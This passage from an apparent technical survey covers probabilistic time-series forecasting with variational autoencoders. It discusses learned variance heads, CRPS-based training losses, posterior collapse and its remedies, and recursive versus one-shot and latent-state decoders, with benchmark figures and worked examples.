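The true variance of real data is unknown, so Wang and colleagues generated a sine wave with two kinds of noise. In one series, the standard deviation of the noise jumps between 0.1 and 1.0. In the other, it follows $0.5 + 0.4\cos t$, out of phase with the sine wave. The correlation between predicted and true standard deviation was 0.985 for the first series and 0.999 for the second. Doubling every predicted standard deviation would leave the correlation unchanged, so it measures how well the model predicts the timing of the volatility but not its level. The model can match a future jump only if the history makes its timing predictable. Wang and colleagues say the method may struggle with extremely abrupt changes within a single time step.

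To isolate the recurrent state, they replaced the GRU with a feed-forward network and with an LSTM, a related recurrent unit. These are the results on ETTh1, hourly readings from an electricity transformer, at a horizon of 96 steps:

| Scale head | CRPS | Outcomes inside 95% intervals | Interval width, in standard deviations of the series | Correlation of neighbouring $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
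| Feed-forward | 0.271 | 91.2% | 1.84 | 0.61 |
| LSTM | 0.255 | 93.6% | 1.62 | 0.78 |
| GRU | 0.252 | 94.4% | 1.53 | 0.84 |

The GRU's intervals are narrower and still contain more of the outcomes, which is good evidence that it makes them wider where outcomes are harder to predict. Wang and colleagues add that its advantage over the feed-forward head grows with the horizon. On ETTh2, which comes from a second electrical transformer, the reduction in CRPS grows from 9% at 96 steps to 12% at 720, but on ETTh1 it shrinks from 7% to 5%.

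The comparison with squared error is harder to interpret. On ETTh1, training the same network on squared error raised the CRPS from 0.252 to 0.287 at 96 steps. On Electricity, which records the consumption of 321 customers, the CRPS rose from 0.069 to 0.363 and the normalised absolute error from 0.089 to 0.362. The squared-error model's two scores are nearly equal, as they are for a point forecast, so its samples must have been almost identical. Its absolute error is also about the same as that of a variant trained without any loss on the future (0.363). The squared-error model seems to have failed to learn to forecast this dataset, which a constant variance alone would not explain.

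Per-window normalisation mattered more than the choice of scale head. Without it, the CRPS on ETTh1 at 96 steps rose to 0.480.

### The same idea in other models

Wang and colleagues also added learned means and variances to three other forecasters: the adversarial model TimeGAN, K²VAE, and PatchTST, a Transformer that reads the history in patches. They used three datasets, four horizons and six training runs per setting. The average CRPS fell in every case, but by very different amounts. At 96 steps on weather data, it fell from 0.131 to 0.074 for PatchTST and from 0.080 to 0.065 for K²VAE. At 720 steps on ETTh1, K²VAE improved only from 0.314 to 0.310. K²VAE's improvement was statistically significant in eight of the twelve settings. With six paired runs, the test they used can reach significance only if the modified model scores better in all six.

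These experiments provide little evidence about the recurrent state. Wang and colleagues list a new loss for K²VAE, and a mean and a scale output for PatchTST and TimeGAN, but do not mention adding a GRU to any of them. It is also unclear what they compared against. They describe K²VAE's original objective as deterministic, although Wu and colleagues' decoder already outputs a standard deviation. The unmodified PatchTST has the same 720-step scores as in their main benchmark, where they say it already had a Gaussian output trained on the same likelihood. The improvement may therefore come from details of the decoder or the training, and not from switching from constant to learned variance.

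*TimeCatcher* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses "volatility-aware" in a different sense. Its variational model amplifies sharp changes in a single forecast and outputs no variance.

### Heavier tails and flexible shapes

Even with a learned variance, each step is normally distributed given $z$. Wang and colleagues tried three richer decoders on the same network: a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails; a mixture of normals; and a normalizing flow on top of the normal output. All three did slightly worse than the normal decoder. On ETTh1 at 192 steps, the CRPS was 0.277 for the normal decoder, 0.286 for the mixture and 0.284 for the flow. On weather data it was 0.067 for the normal decoder and 0.070 to 0.071 for the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that the t distribution accommodates large errors in its tails and so weakens the $1/\sigma^2$ weighting, and that the extra flexibility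 of the mixture and the flow makes them harder to train. The differences are small, and the test covers two datasets at one horizon. The CRPS also gives little weight to the far tails, where a t distribution would help most.

Frion, Drumetz and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting*, avoid choosing a noise distribution for the outputs. Their encoder maps the current state of the series to a normal distribution over latent values, and a matrix $K$ advances these values in time. If the initial covariance is $\Sigma_0$, the covariance after $t$ steps is $K^t \Sigma_0 (K^t)^\top$. An invertible network $\phi$ links the first group of latent values to the data, so the density of a future state follows from the change-of-variables rule:

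$$p(x_t) = p_{z_t}\big(\phi(x_t)\big)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial \phi(x_t)}{\partial x_t}\right|.$$

If $\phi$ were a logarithm, for example, the forecast would be lognormal, which is always positive and skewed to the right. The likelihood is exact at each future time, so training needs neither squared error nor a decoder variance. Randomness enters only through the starting point, so $K$ has to produce any widening of the forecast over time.

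### VAEneu: CRPS in place of the likelihood

VAEneu, from 2024, drops the density altogether. Koochali and colleagues train a conditional VAE to forecast one step, with an encoder that takes the history and the next value as input. For each training example they draw eight values of $z$ from the encoder and decode each into a number $\hat y$, with no decoder noise. The loss is the sample form of the CRPS plus the KL term:

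$$\mathbb{E}|\hat y - y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|\hat y - \hat y'| + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

A shuffled copy of the eight samples serves as $\hat y'$, which avoids a second pass through the decoder. With a single sample, the CRPS part is the absolute error. On three datasets, Koochali and colleagues found that accuracy improved as they raised the number of samples from 1 to 128. Using 4 to 32 samples gave good results with little extra training time.

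They compared VAEneu with 12 other forecasters on 12 single series, including gold prices, river flow and internet traffic, and trained each model three times. All the baselines except one ran with default settings. One of VAEneu's two versions, recurrent or convolutional, had the best CRPS on five datasets. Across all the datasets, a significance test could not separate VAEneu from five of the baselines:

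- DeepAR, a recurrent network that outputs a normal distribution for the next step
- ForGAN, an adversarial forecaster
- TFT, an attention-based network that outputs quantiles
- WaveNet, a convolutional network
- a Transformer

DeepAR trains on a likelihood with a learned variance, so the test does not show that the scoring loss is generally better than such a likelihood.

The scoring loss helps when the distribution of the next value is far from normal. Koochali built a dataset from the Lorenz equations in which, for some histories, the next value follows a two-peaked distribution. DeepAR failed to reproduce this distribution, while VAEneu and ForGAN matched it closely. DeepAR also did well for histories where the distribution was close to normal. VAEneu had the best one-step score on 10 of 12 real or simulated public series, though the comparison included only DeepAR and several versions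 of ForGAN.

### Does minimising the CRPS maximise the likelihood?

Koochali and colleagues argue that minimising the CRPS effectively optimises the likelihood of the predictive distribution, because the CRPS is strictly proper. Both scores are best at the true distribution if the model is flexible enough and forecasts from the history alone. But they lead to different forecasts when the model cannot represent that distribution, and adding the KL term to the CRPS does not give a lower bound on $\log p(y \mid x)$.

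A larger problem is that the samples come from an encoder that has already received the outcome $y$. Given $y$, the best forecast is $y$ itself, so the CRPS part of the loss is lowest, at zero, when all eight samples equal $y$. Only the KL term keeps the samples spread out, and the balance between the two terms depends on the units of the series, because the CRPS scales with the data and the KL term does not.

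A linear example shows how much this matters. Suppose the next value, given the history, is normal with standard deviation $\tau$, and the encoder and decoder are linear with normal noise. Minimising VAEneu's loss and then drawing $z$ from the prior gives a normal forecast with the right mean. The table gives the forecast's standard deviation, computed numerically, divided by $\tau$.

| True standard deviation $\tau$, in the units the network receives | Exact CRPS | CRPS from eight shuffled samples |
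|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.84 |

Training on the ELBO with a learned decoder variance would give 1.00 in every row. The exact CRPS makes the forecast too wide because its spread term separates the samples for each outcome, and the movement of $z$ with the outcome adds to that separation. The errors are modest here, which may explain why VAEneu performs well in practice. However, they change with the units, so the loss cannot be equivalent to the likelihood.

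The last column differs because of the shuffling. An ordinary random shuffle pairs each sample with itself one time in eight on average, which makes the spread term an eighth too small and favours narrower forecasts.

### Scoring draws from the prior

The score keeps its guarantee if the samples come from the distribution that the forecaster will use. Koochali tested this with CRPS-ForGAN, whose generator takes the history and pure noise as input and trains on the same CRPS loss plus an adversarial loss. In the one-step tests, its convolutional version was statistically tied with VAEneu. VAEneu's decoder and ForGAN's generator have the same structure, so VAEneu's encoder apparently added little to one-step forecasts.

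*Deterministic and probabilistic neural surrogates of global hybrid-Vlasov simulations* (2026), on forecasting simulated plasma, uses samples of $z$ from both the encoder and the learned prior. The model first trains on the ELBO, with $z$ from an encoder that receives the true next state. Fine-tuning then adds a CRPS term, computed from two independent samples from the learned prior. Each fine-tuning update requires three forecasts, one for the ELBO and two for the CRPS. The CRPS's spread term compares the two samples only with each other, so the estimate is unbiased but noisy.

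If the samples are drawn from the prior and the truth and the forecast are both normal, the shuffling bias from training on eight samples makes the forecast's standard deviation 21% too small. The nominal 95% interval then contains the outcome 88% of the time. With 32 samples, the standard deviation is 6% too small.

Recent forecasters that train on sampled paths mostly do without a VAE's encoder. *Koopman Generative Operators for Efficient Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) gives equal weight to a sample-based score, again with shuffled copies, and to the pinball loss at a set of quantile levels. The first part is called an energy score, but it measures the distance between two paths by summing the absolute differences at each step, so it equals the sum of the CRPS values over the horizon. The pinball loss is also computed separately for each step, so neither part of the objective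 rewards correct dependence between steps.

*Deep Generative Transformers for Probabilistic Time Series and Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2026) uses the ordinary straight-line distance between whole paths, which does not split in this way. Its model, Enformer, injects noise into a Transformer and produces $M$ complete futures $\hat y^{(1)}, \dots, \hat y^{(M)}$ for each training window. The loss is

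$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat y^{(m)} - y\big\|_2 - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\|\hat y^{(i)} - \hat y^{(j)}\big\|_2.$$

Dividing by $M(M-1)$ instead of $M^2$ removes the bias towards narrow forecasts. A forecasting VAE trained this way on prior draws would have to decode at least two full paths for every training window.

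## When the latent variable goes unused

A conditional VAE can reach a good ELBO without using its latent variable. In posterior collapse, the encoder returns the prior for every training window, so the KL term is zero, and the decoder's output does not depend on $z$. Collapse can also be partial, affecting only some components of $z$ while others still carry information about the future. It can occur even when the encoder takes the true future as input, so it is a different problem from the one that past-only encoders have.

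Forecasting models are prone to collapse because the decoder also receives the history, which often predicts much of the future. The latent variable $z$ can add only the remaining information, and the KL term penalizes whatever information it carries. *Deep Sequence Learning for Video Anticipation* (Aliakbarian, 2020) forecasts human movement with conditional VAEs and proposes a remedy for collapse when the dataset is deterministic, the conditioning signal is strong and the decoder is expressive. Many forecasting problems meet these conditions.

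A recursive decoder can do without $z$ because, by the chain rule, one-step predictions that use all the earlier values can reproduce any joint distribution. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) explains why collapse is then optimal. If the decoder already matches the real distribution without $z$, the log-likelihood cannot improve, and an encoder that returns the prior makes the ELBO equal to the log-likelihood. A model that used $z$ could at best equal this ELBO, and only if its encoder matched the posterior exactly.

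### What a collapsed forecaster still produces

A collapsed one-shot forecaster produces one mean path with decoder noise around it. If the decoder learns a variance for each step, the marginals can still be good. For the three-step autoregressive series, this gives the independent forecast, which has the right marginals but too low a bound on the total. A collapsed forecaster that outputs only decoder means would draw the same path every time.

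A collapsed recursive forecaster loses less, because feeding sampled values back in keeps the steps dependent. It can still get the shape of the distribution wrong. In the factory example, a recursive decoder with normal one-step distributions would keep the two days dependent, but many of its paths would fall in the empty range between the two regimes.

### The linear case

Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, worked out exactly when a linear conditional VAE collapses. Their model is

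$$q(z \mid x, y) = \mathcal{N}(W_1 x + W_2 y,\, \Sigma), \qquad p(y \mid z, x) = \mathcal{N}(U_1 z + U_2 x,\, \eta_{\mathrm{dec}}^2 I), \qquad p(z) = \mathcal{N}(0,\, \eta_{\mathrm{enc}}^2 I).$$

Training optimizes the four matrices and the diagonal encoder covariance $\Sigma$. The variances $\eta_{\mathrm{dec}}^2$ and $\eta_{\mathrm{enc}}^2$ are fixed, and the KL term has weight $\beta$.

The theorem uses whitened versions of the history and the future, $\tilde x$ and $\tilde y$, which are rotated and rescaled so that their components are uncorrelated with variance 1. Let $Z = \mathbb{E}[\tilde x \tilde y^\top]$, and write the second-moment matrix of the future as $\mathbb{E}[yy^\top] = P_B \Psi P_B^\top$, with the positive eigenvalues in $\Psi$. Define

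$$E = P_B \Psi^{1/2}\,(I - Z^\top Z)\,\Psi^{1/2} P_B^\top,$$

with singular values $\theta_1 \ge \theta_2 \ge \dots$, set to zero beyond the number of output dimensions. At the global optimum, the singular values of $U_1$, the map from $z$ to the future, are

$$\omega_i = \frac{1}{\eta_{\mathrm{enc}}}\sqrt{\max\big(0,\; \theta_i - \beta\,\eta_{\mathrm{dec}}^2\big)}.$$

The matching encoder variance is $\beta\,\eta_{\mathrm{enc}}^2\,\eta_{\mathrm{dec}}^2/\theta_i$ if $\theta_i \ge \beta\,\eta_{\mathrm{dec}}^2$. Otherwise it is $\eta_{\mathrm{enc}}^2$, the prior variance, and that direction has collapsed.

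If the data have zero mean, $E$ is the residual covariance of the future after a linear regression on the history. The optimal $U_2$ is that regression, and $W_1$ subtracts its prediction, so the encoder's mean depends only on the forecast error. The model therefore uses a latent direction only if the variance of the future given the past, in that direction, exceeds $\beta$ times the decoder variance.

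Probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA) follows the same rule. It models data as a few shared factors plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. With $\sigma^2$ fixed, its best fit keeps only the principal components whose variance exceeds $\sigma^2$. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker et al., 2019) proves that a linear VAE without a history has the same optimum as probabilistic PCA, and that its ELBO adds no local maxima to those of the likelihood. The KL term alone therefore does not cause posterior collapse in the linear case. The conditional theorem applies the same rule to the forecast errors instead of the data.

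Dang and colleagues point out that a stronger correlation between $x$ and $y$ leads to more collapse, because it leaves less for $z$ to explain. If the history determined the future completely, $E$ would be zero and every direction would correctly collapse. Collapse is harmful when it affects directions that are uncertain but fall below a threshold set by an arbitrary decoder variance.

### The autoregressive example

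The covariance matrix of the three-step example has eigenvalues 3.57, 0.74 and 0.38, which add up to 4.69, the total variance of the three steps. The largest corresponds to all three steps moving in the same direction. With $\beta = 1$ and at least three latent components, the theorem gives the following.

| Decoder variance | Surviving directions | Summed variance, decoder means only | Summed variance, with decoder noise |
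|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.31 | 4.81 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4.39 | 4.69 |

With a decoder variance of 1, the decoder means account for 2.57 of the total variance of 4.69, and the noise adds 3, which brings the total to 5.57. The excess shows up in the change from day 1 to day 2, which has a standard deviation of 1.47 instead of 1.02. The sum over the three days has a standard deviation of 3.20, almost exactly the true 3.19. With a decoder variance of 0.1, the model keeps all three directions, and the paths with noise have exactly the right covariance matrix.

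The scale of the data matters as much as the decoder variance. If we divide the series by its long-run standard deviation, as forecasters usually do, the eigenvalues become 1.28, 0.27 and 0.14. With a decoder variance of 1, the decoder means then account for only 0.28 of the total variance of 1.69.

Over a long horizon, the latent variable can encode slow movements even if their variance at each step is small. A shift of a whole 96-step path with a variance of only 0.05 at each step has an eigenvalue of $96 \times 0.05 = 4.8$, which exceeds a decoder variance of 1, so the model still encodes it. A fluctuation confined to one step would need a variance above 1. A small $z$ also favors movements shared across steps, but here the preference remains however many latent components the model has. Averaging the squared error over 96 steps implies a decoder variance of 48, and the model would then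 stop encoding even the shift.

### Evidence from nonlinear models

Dang and colleagues tested the prediction on handwritten digits, with one quarter of each image as $x$ and the rest as $y$. They trained separate models on the digits 1, 9 and 7, whose sixteen largest $\theta_i$ add up to 6.41, 13.42 and 18.64. Fewer latent components collapsed as this sum grew, whether the networks were linear, fully connected or convolutional. Lowering $\beta$ or the decoder variance also reduced collapse.

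Lucas and colleagues also used digits, varying the decoder variance of a nonlinear VAE with 200 latent components. They counted a component as collapsed if its KL divergence was below 0.01 for at least 99% of the images.

| Decoder variance | Collapsed components | ELBO on the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 90% | −1,450 |
| Fixed at 1 | 27% | −1,022 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 3% | −3,697 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0% | −38,613 |
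| Learned, starting at 10 | 74% | −1,022 |
| Learned, starting at 1 | 48% | −1,011 |

The best model had nearly half its latent components collapsed, so a forecaster should not try to eliminate collapse for its own sake. A very small fixed decoder variance kept every component in use but gave by far the worst ELBO, because it penalises the remaining errors heavily. Learning the variance worked best, although the starting value still mattered, which the linear theory does not predict.

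Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derive a threshold for complete collapse without assuming linear networks. The collapsed solution becomes stable once the decoder variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance. When they tested a nonlinear VAE on synthetic data whose largest covariance eigenvalue was 1, the KL divergence fell to zero at a decoder variance of 1, as predicted.

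Stability concerns only small changes to the model, so a better solution may exist further away. Suppose an electricity price, measured as its deviation from normal, spikes to 10 with probability 0.5% and is otherwise 0. Its variance is about 0.5, so a decoder variance of 1 makes the collapsed solution stable. A nonlinear decoder that maps the outer tail of the prior to the spike still has a higher ELBO, because the spike lies about ten standard deviations from the collapsed model's mean. Gradient descent that starts near the collapsed solution may never find the better one.

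### Detecting collapse

The usual check for unused latent components is to average each component's KL divergence over held-out windows. In the linear model with $\beta = 1$, a surviving direction has an average KL of $\tfrac12 \log(\theta_i/\eta_{\mathrm{dec}}^2)$. In the autoregressive example with a decoder variance of 1, the average KL is 0.64 for one component and zero for the others.

Burda and colleagues introduced another common statistic, the variance of the encoder's mean across the data, and counted a component as active if this variance exceeds 0.01. The surviving component has a variance of 0.72. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) compared this rule with an entropy-based criterion on 180 trained models, and the two disagreed on fewer than 1% of components.

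These checks need some care in a forecaster:

- **A learned prior.** The encoder's mean can vary from window to window only because the prior's mean follows the history. A collapsed component would then look active. Sicks, Grimm and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Value-at-Risk by Temporal VAE*, solve a similar problem by subtracting the prior's mean before they compute the variance.
- **KL without information.** The average KL is the mutual information between $z$ and the data plus the divergence between the encoder's pooled draws and the prior. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, observed training runs in which the KL rose while the mutual information stayed small.
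- **Rotated components.** Dang and colleagues fixed the encoder variance at 1 in a linear model with five components, and none collapsed, whereas three did when the model learned the variance. The map to the output can still have low rank in such a model, with its few useful directions spread over all the components.

We can test directly whether the decoder uses $z$ by decoding each validation window twice, once with its own encoder draw and once with a fresh draw from the prior for the same history. In the autoregressive example with a decoder variance of 1, the squared error summed over the three steps is 2.12 with the encoder's $z$ and 7.26 with the prior's. A collapsed model would give 4.69 both times. Shuffling $z$ between windows also works under a fixed prior. With a learned prior, a larger error after shuffling may only reflect the mismatch between $z$ and the history.

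The most relevant number for the forecasts is the variance of the decoded means over prior draws as a share of the forecast variance, which is 46% in this example (2.57 out of 5.57). *Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) reports similar checks. Fixing $z$ at its mean gave one coherent motion, sampling it gave distinct futures, and changing it halfway through altered the phase of the movement. These checks show that $z$ has an effect, but only calibration on held-out data can show that the spread is the right size.

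### Changing the objective

The theorem suggests correcting the decoder variance first. Lowering $\beta$ is equivalent during training, but not when the model generates paths. In the autoregressive example, $\beta = 0.2$ with a decoder variance of 1 trains the same networks as $\beta = 1$ with a variance of 0.2. All three directions remain active, but sampling with the nominal noise variance of 1 gives a summed variance of 7.09, while sampling with a noise variance of 0.2 gives exactly the correct value, 4.69.

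*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) shows that a linear model collapses completely when all the eigenvalues are equal, even if its variance is learned. This collapse is harmless for a forecaster, because independent noise of equal size then describes the errors perfectly.

KL annealing starts with a small weight on the KL term and raises it to 1 during training, so that the decoder can learn to use $z$ before the full penalty applies. Sicks and colleagues needed it for stock returns, where the signal is weak and their model otherwise collapsed at the start of training. With annealing, their model used two of ten latent components per time step for 22 German stocks and four for 397 American ones. On pure noise it correctly used none. Its forecasts had a worse joint negative log-likelihood than those of a multivariate GARCH model, 20.35 against 18.69. Annealing also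 adds a schedule to tune, and the objective is not the ELBO during the warm-up. Lucas and colleagues found that the model typically collapses again once ordinary training resumes.

Free bits stop the penalty from pushing the KL of a component below a floor $\lambda$. In the notation of a conditional VAE, the KL term becomes

$$\sum_j \max\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j \mid x, y)\,\|\,p(z_j \mid x)\big),\; \lambda\Big).$$

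A component whose KL is below the floor has no KL gradient, so the model can use it up to the floor without a larger penalty. Lucas and colleagues cite reports that this makes training less stable, and *Learning deep autoregressive models for hierarchical data* (2021) proposes a version with a smoother transition at the floor.

Free bits can also make $z$ carry information that the forecast does not need. Suppose a model with one latent component and a fixed decoder variance of 1 forecasts a single step whose true variance is 0.5. If the model collapses, its forecast variance is 1. Free bits with $\lambda = 0.5$ give the decoder's mean a variance of 0.32, which raises the forecast variance to 1.32. If the decoder learns its variance, the forecast is correct with or without free bits. Forcing the model to use $z$ is worthwhile only when the decoder noise cannot represent the dependence between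 steps or an unusual distribution shape.

Another option is to fine-tune with a CRPS term on prior draws, as in the plasma model. *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Hierarchical Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on the variational objective alone tended to give forecasts with too little variance, and that adding the CRPS term improved both calibration and accuracy. Forecasts can be too narrow without collapse, but in either case the spread term in the CRPS favours a decoder that responds to $z$.

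### Changing the encoder or the decoder's input

He and colleagues trace collapse to the early stages of training. The decoder begins to depend on $z$, but the encoder lags behind the true posterior, and the resulting gap in the ELBO pushes the decoder back towards ignoring $z$. To prevent this, they update the encoder until it stops improving, usually 30 to 100 times, before each decoder update. They return to ordinary training when the mutual information stops rising, generally within five passes through the data. Total training time was 2.2 to 3.7 times that of a standard VAE.

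A more direct approach is to weaken the decoder's access to information outside $z$. Sicks and colleagues do not give their decoder the past returns, so it can get information about them only through $z$. Aliakbarian instead combines randomly selected components of the history's representation with components of the random vector, and changes the selection with each training batch. This prevents the decoder from learning a fixed rule for separating the two, which it could do if they were concatenated. A follow-up, *Contextually Plausible and Diverse 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2019), makes the distribution of $z$ depend on a sampled encoding of the history and gives the decoder only $z$.

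The clearest comparison of the remedies' drawbacks comes from work on text. *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (Long, Cao and Cheung, 2019) compares several remedies on Yahoo texts about 79 words long, using the same kind of recurrent decoder as He and colleagues. The table combines results from both papers.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Average KL | Active components (of 32) |
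|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network without $z$ | 328.0 | – | – |
| Standard VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| KL annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 | 0 |
| KL weight fixed at 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 | 20 |
| Randomly dropping words from the decoder's input | 330.7 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Feeding $z$ to more layers of the decoder | 328.1 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Encoder that pools all its hidden states | 327.2 | 3.7 | 9 |
| Extra encoder updates with annealing | 326.7 | 5.7 | 15 |

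Reducing the KL weight and dropping words each produced an active $z$ but a worse likelihood than the network without $z$. Long and colleagues propose pooling, which replaces the encoder's last hidden state with a summary of all its states, so that different sequences get more distinct representations. Pooling achieved most of the gain from the extra encoder updates with far less computation. Even the best method improved on the network without $z$ by only 1.3 units out of 328, because a strong recursive decoder already models most of the structure.

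Researchers are still proposing remedies. Song, Kim and Lee (2025) add a latent reconstruction loss and test it on images in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*. *λ-VAE* (2026) equalises variances among the latent components.

### Collapse in time-series latent diffusion

*A Study of Posterior Stability for Time-Series Latent Diffusion* (Li, Cheng and van der Schaar, 2024) examines collapse in latent diffusion models that generate time series. Latent diffusion first trains a VAE to compress each series into $z$. A diffusion model, which turns noise into samples through many small denoising steps, then learns the distribution of $z$. If the VAE has collapsed, that distribution is the standard normal prior, so the diffusion model has nothing to learn and the whole system is no more expressive than a VAE.

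Researchers measured how much a recursive decoder uses $z$ by gradually moving all its inputs from zero to their actual values and dividing the resulting change in output among the inputs. The shares add up to 1 and can be negative. On 500 series from each of two sets of hospital records, WARDS and MIMIC, the share of $z$ fell almost exponentially towards zero as the series progressed. When they shuffled the time steps, which removes any real dependence between neighbours, the previous value still had a share of about 0.1 to 0.2. They call this "dependency illusion" and suggest overfitting as a possible cause.

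A near-zero share for $z$ is not always a fault. In a first-order autoregression, the previous value contains all the past information relevant to the next one, so a recursive decoder does not need $z$. The result for shuffled series is stronger evidence of a problem, because there the decoder depends on an input that carries no information.

Their fix removes the KL term, since the diffusion model can learn whatever distribution the encoder produces. The encoder's output goes through a small random number of the diffusion model's noising steps, which add the noise that a VAE's encoder would have added. In an extra loss term, the decoder receives a $z$ that is almost pure noise and is penalised for giving the true series a high likelihood, which it could do only by relying on earlier values. With this training, the share of $z$ settled near 0.5.

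They compared the generated series with real ones by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. Lower is better. These are the results with a recurrent decoder:

| Method | MIMIC | WARDS | Earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion | 5.19 | 7.52 | 5.87 |
| With KL annealing | 4.28 | 5.74 | 3.88 |
| With random masking of the decoder's input | 4.73 | 6.01 | 4.26 |
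| With $z$ fed to the decoder at every step | 3.91 | 4.95 | 3.74 |
| Without the KL term and with the extra loss | 2.29 | 3.16 | 2.67 |

All the remedies helped, and the new method more than halved the original distance on every dataset. A Transformer decoder gave the same ranking except on the earthquake data, where annealing did slightly better than feeding $z$ to every step. The experiments generate whole series and do not forecast from a history. A history would give the decoder another way to bypass $z$. The method also needs a diffusion model to sample $z$, and because it penalizes uninformative draws, its training objective is no longer a bound on the likelihood.

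## Producing many steps: all at once, one by one, or through latent dynamics

A forecasting VAE can decode a single $z$ into all $H$ future values at once, forecast one step at a time and feed its own outputs back in, or move a latent state forward in time and decode it at each step. The choice affects how much the decoder relies on $z$, how errors grow with the horizon, and what randomness links one step to the next.

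### One draw for the whole horizon

One-shot models such as TARFVAE draw one $z$ and decode it into all of $y$. Training compares every step with its true value directly, so a mistake at step 49 does not feed into step 50. Sampling a path takes one pass through the decoder.

A one-shot decoder's output layer fixes $H$, so a model with 96 outputs cannot forecast a 97th step without new weights. The decoder must also learn separately the values that a simple rule would generate. For the autoregressive series, a linear one-shot decoder estimates 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on as unrelated numbers, although they are all powers of 0.8. If $z$ is the only source of dependence between steps, a series with short memory also needs more latent components as the horizon grows.

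### One step at a time

A recursive VAE learns a distribution for the next value only, with a new latent variable at each step:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \int p(y_h \mid z_h, x, y_1, \dots, y_{h-1})\; p(z_h \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{h-1})\, dz_h.$$

Each factor has its own ELBO, and the sum of these bounds is a lower bound on $\log p(y \mid x)$. Training therefore uses the true past values as inputs, which is called teacher forcing, and the resulting objective is correct for the whole path. A model that learned the exact one-step distribution for every possible past would also sample correct paths over any horizon.

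Real models learn it only approximately, and the recursion that makes the uncertainty grow also makes the errors grow. If the learned one-step mean for the autoregressive series is 0.1 too high, the expected squared error of a one-step forecast rises by only 1%, but the bias builds up to 0.5 over the horizon. If the series had a coefficient of 0.99 instead of 0.8, the bias would approach 10, which is more than that series' long-run standard deviation of 7.1. An error in the learned coefficient can also make the spread wrong. If the model learns 0.85 instead of 0.8, the forecast variance levels off at 3.60 instead of 2.78.

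Teacher forcing also does not determine how the model behaves on inputs that never occur in real data. Suppose a noise-free series shrinks by 10% at each step, and a model predicts the next value from the last two. The rules $0.9\,y_{h-1}$ and $2.1\,y_{h-1} - 1.08\,y_{h-2}$ both predict this series without error, because neighbouring values always have the same ratio, so the training data cannot distinguish them. But when the second rule runs on its own output, any gap between a value and 0.9 times the previous one is multiplied by 1.2 at each step. If the series starts at 10, an error of 0.001 in the latest value grows to about 25 after 48 steps, when the true value is 0.06.

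The usual remedy is to fine-tune on rollouts, which are multi-step forecasts in which the model's outputs become its inputs. This needs some care with a probabilistic model, because a sampled path and the real path diverge by chance alone. Suppose the model draws the first step of the autoregressive series and then learns to predict the real second step from its own draw. The best coefficient is then 0.512 instead of 0.8, because the noise in the draw differs from the noise in the real series. Training on sampled rollouts with squared error would therefore make the model underestimate the series' persistence.

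A conditional VAE can avoid this because, during a rollout, its encoder receives both the true next value and the model's own previous output, so it can supply a $z$ that brings the path back towards the real one. The decoder then trains on slightly wrong inputs without learning to ignore them. The other way is to let several paths run freely and score them as a group with a proper scoring rule. The weather models at the end of this section use one or both of these methods.

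Results on electricity transformer data are consistent with errors growing in recursive forecasts. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the recursive diffusion model TimeGrad had a CRPS of 0.273 on ETTh1 at 24 steps, better than the 0.314 of PatchTST with a normal output. At 720 steps, TimeGrad's score was 0.523 and PatchTST's was 0.323. Recursion cannot be the only cause of TimeGrad's decline, though, because CSDI, a diffusion model that generates all the steps together, went from 0.262 to 0.528 over the same horizons.

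### A latent state with its own transition law

The third design gives the latent variable a law of motion. A sequence $z_1, \dots, z_H$ evolves from the history, and each $z_h$ produces one future value or patch:

$$p(y, z_1, \dots, z_H \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} p(z_h \mid z_{h-1}, x)\; p(y_h \mid z_h, x),$$

where $z_0$ is a summary of the history. To draw a path, the forecaster samples $z_1$, then $z_2$ given $z_1$, and so on, and decodes each one. The outputs never return as inputs.

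This matters when the observations contain measurement noise. Let $z_h$ be the autoregressive series and $y_h$ a meter's reading of it, with reading errors of variance 0.25. The correlation between readings five steps apart is 0.30. A recursive model that predicts each reading from the previous one learns a coefficient of 0.73, which gives a correlation of only 0.21 at five steps, because it treats reading errors as real movements. A latent state separates the series from the reading errors. A recursive model could also recover the longer memory, but it would need many past readings as input.

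To train the model, the encoder follows the same chain as the transition law, $q(z_1, \dots, z_H \mid x, y) = \prod_h q(z_h \mid z_{h-1}, x, y)$. Substituting both products into the ELBO turns the logarithms into sums, and the bound becomes

$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log p(y_h \mid z_h, x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_h \mid z_{h-1}, x, y)\,\|\,p(z_h \mid z_{h-1}, x)\big)\Big].$$

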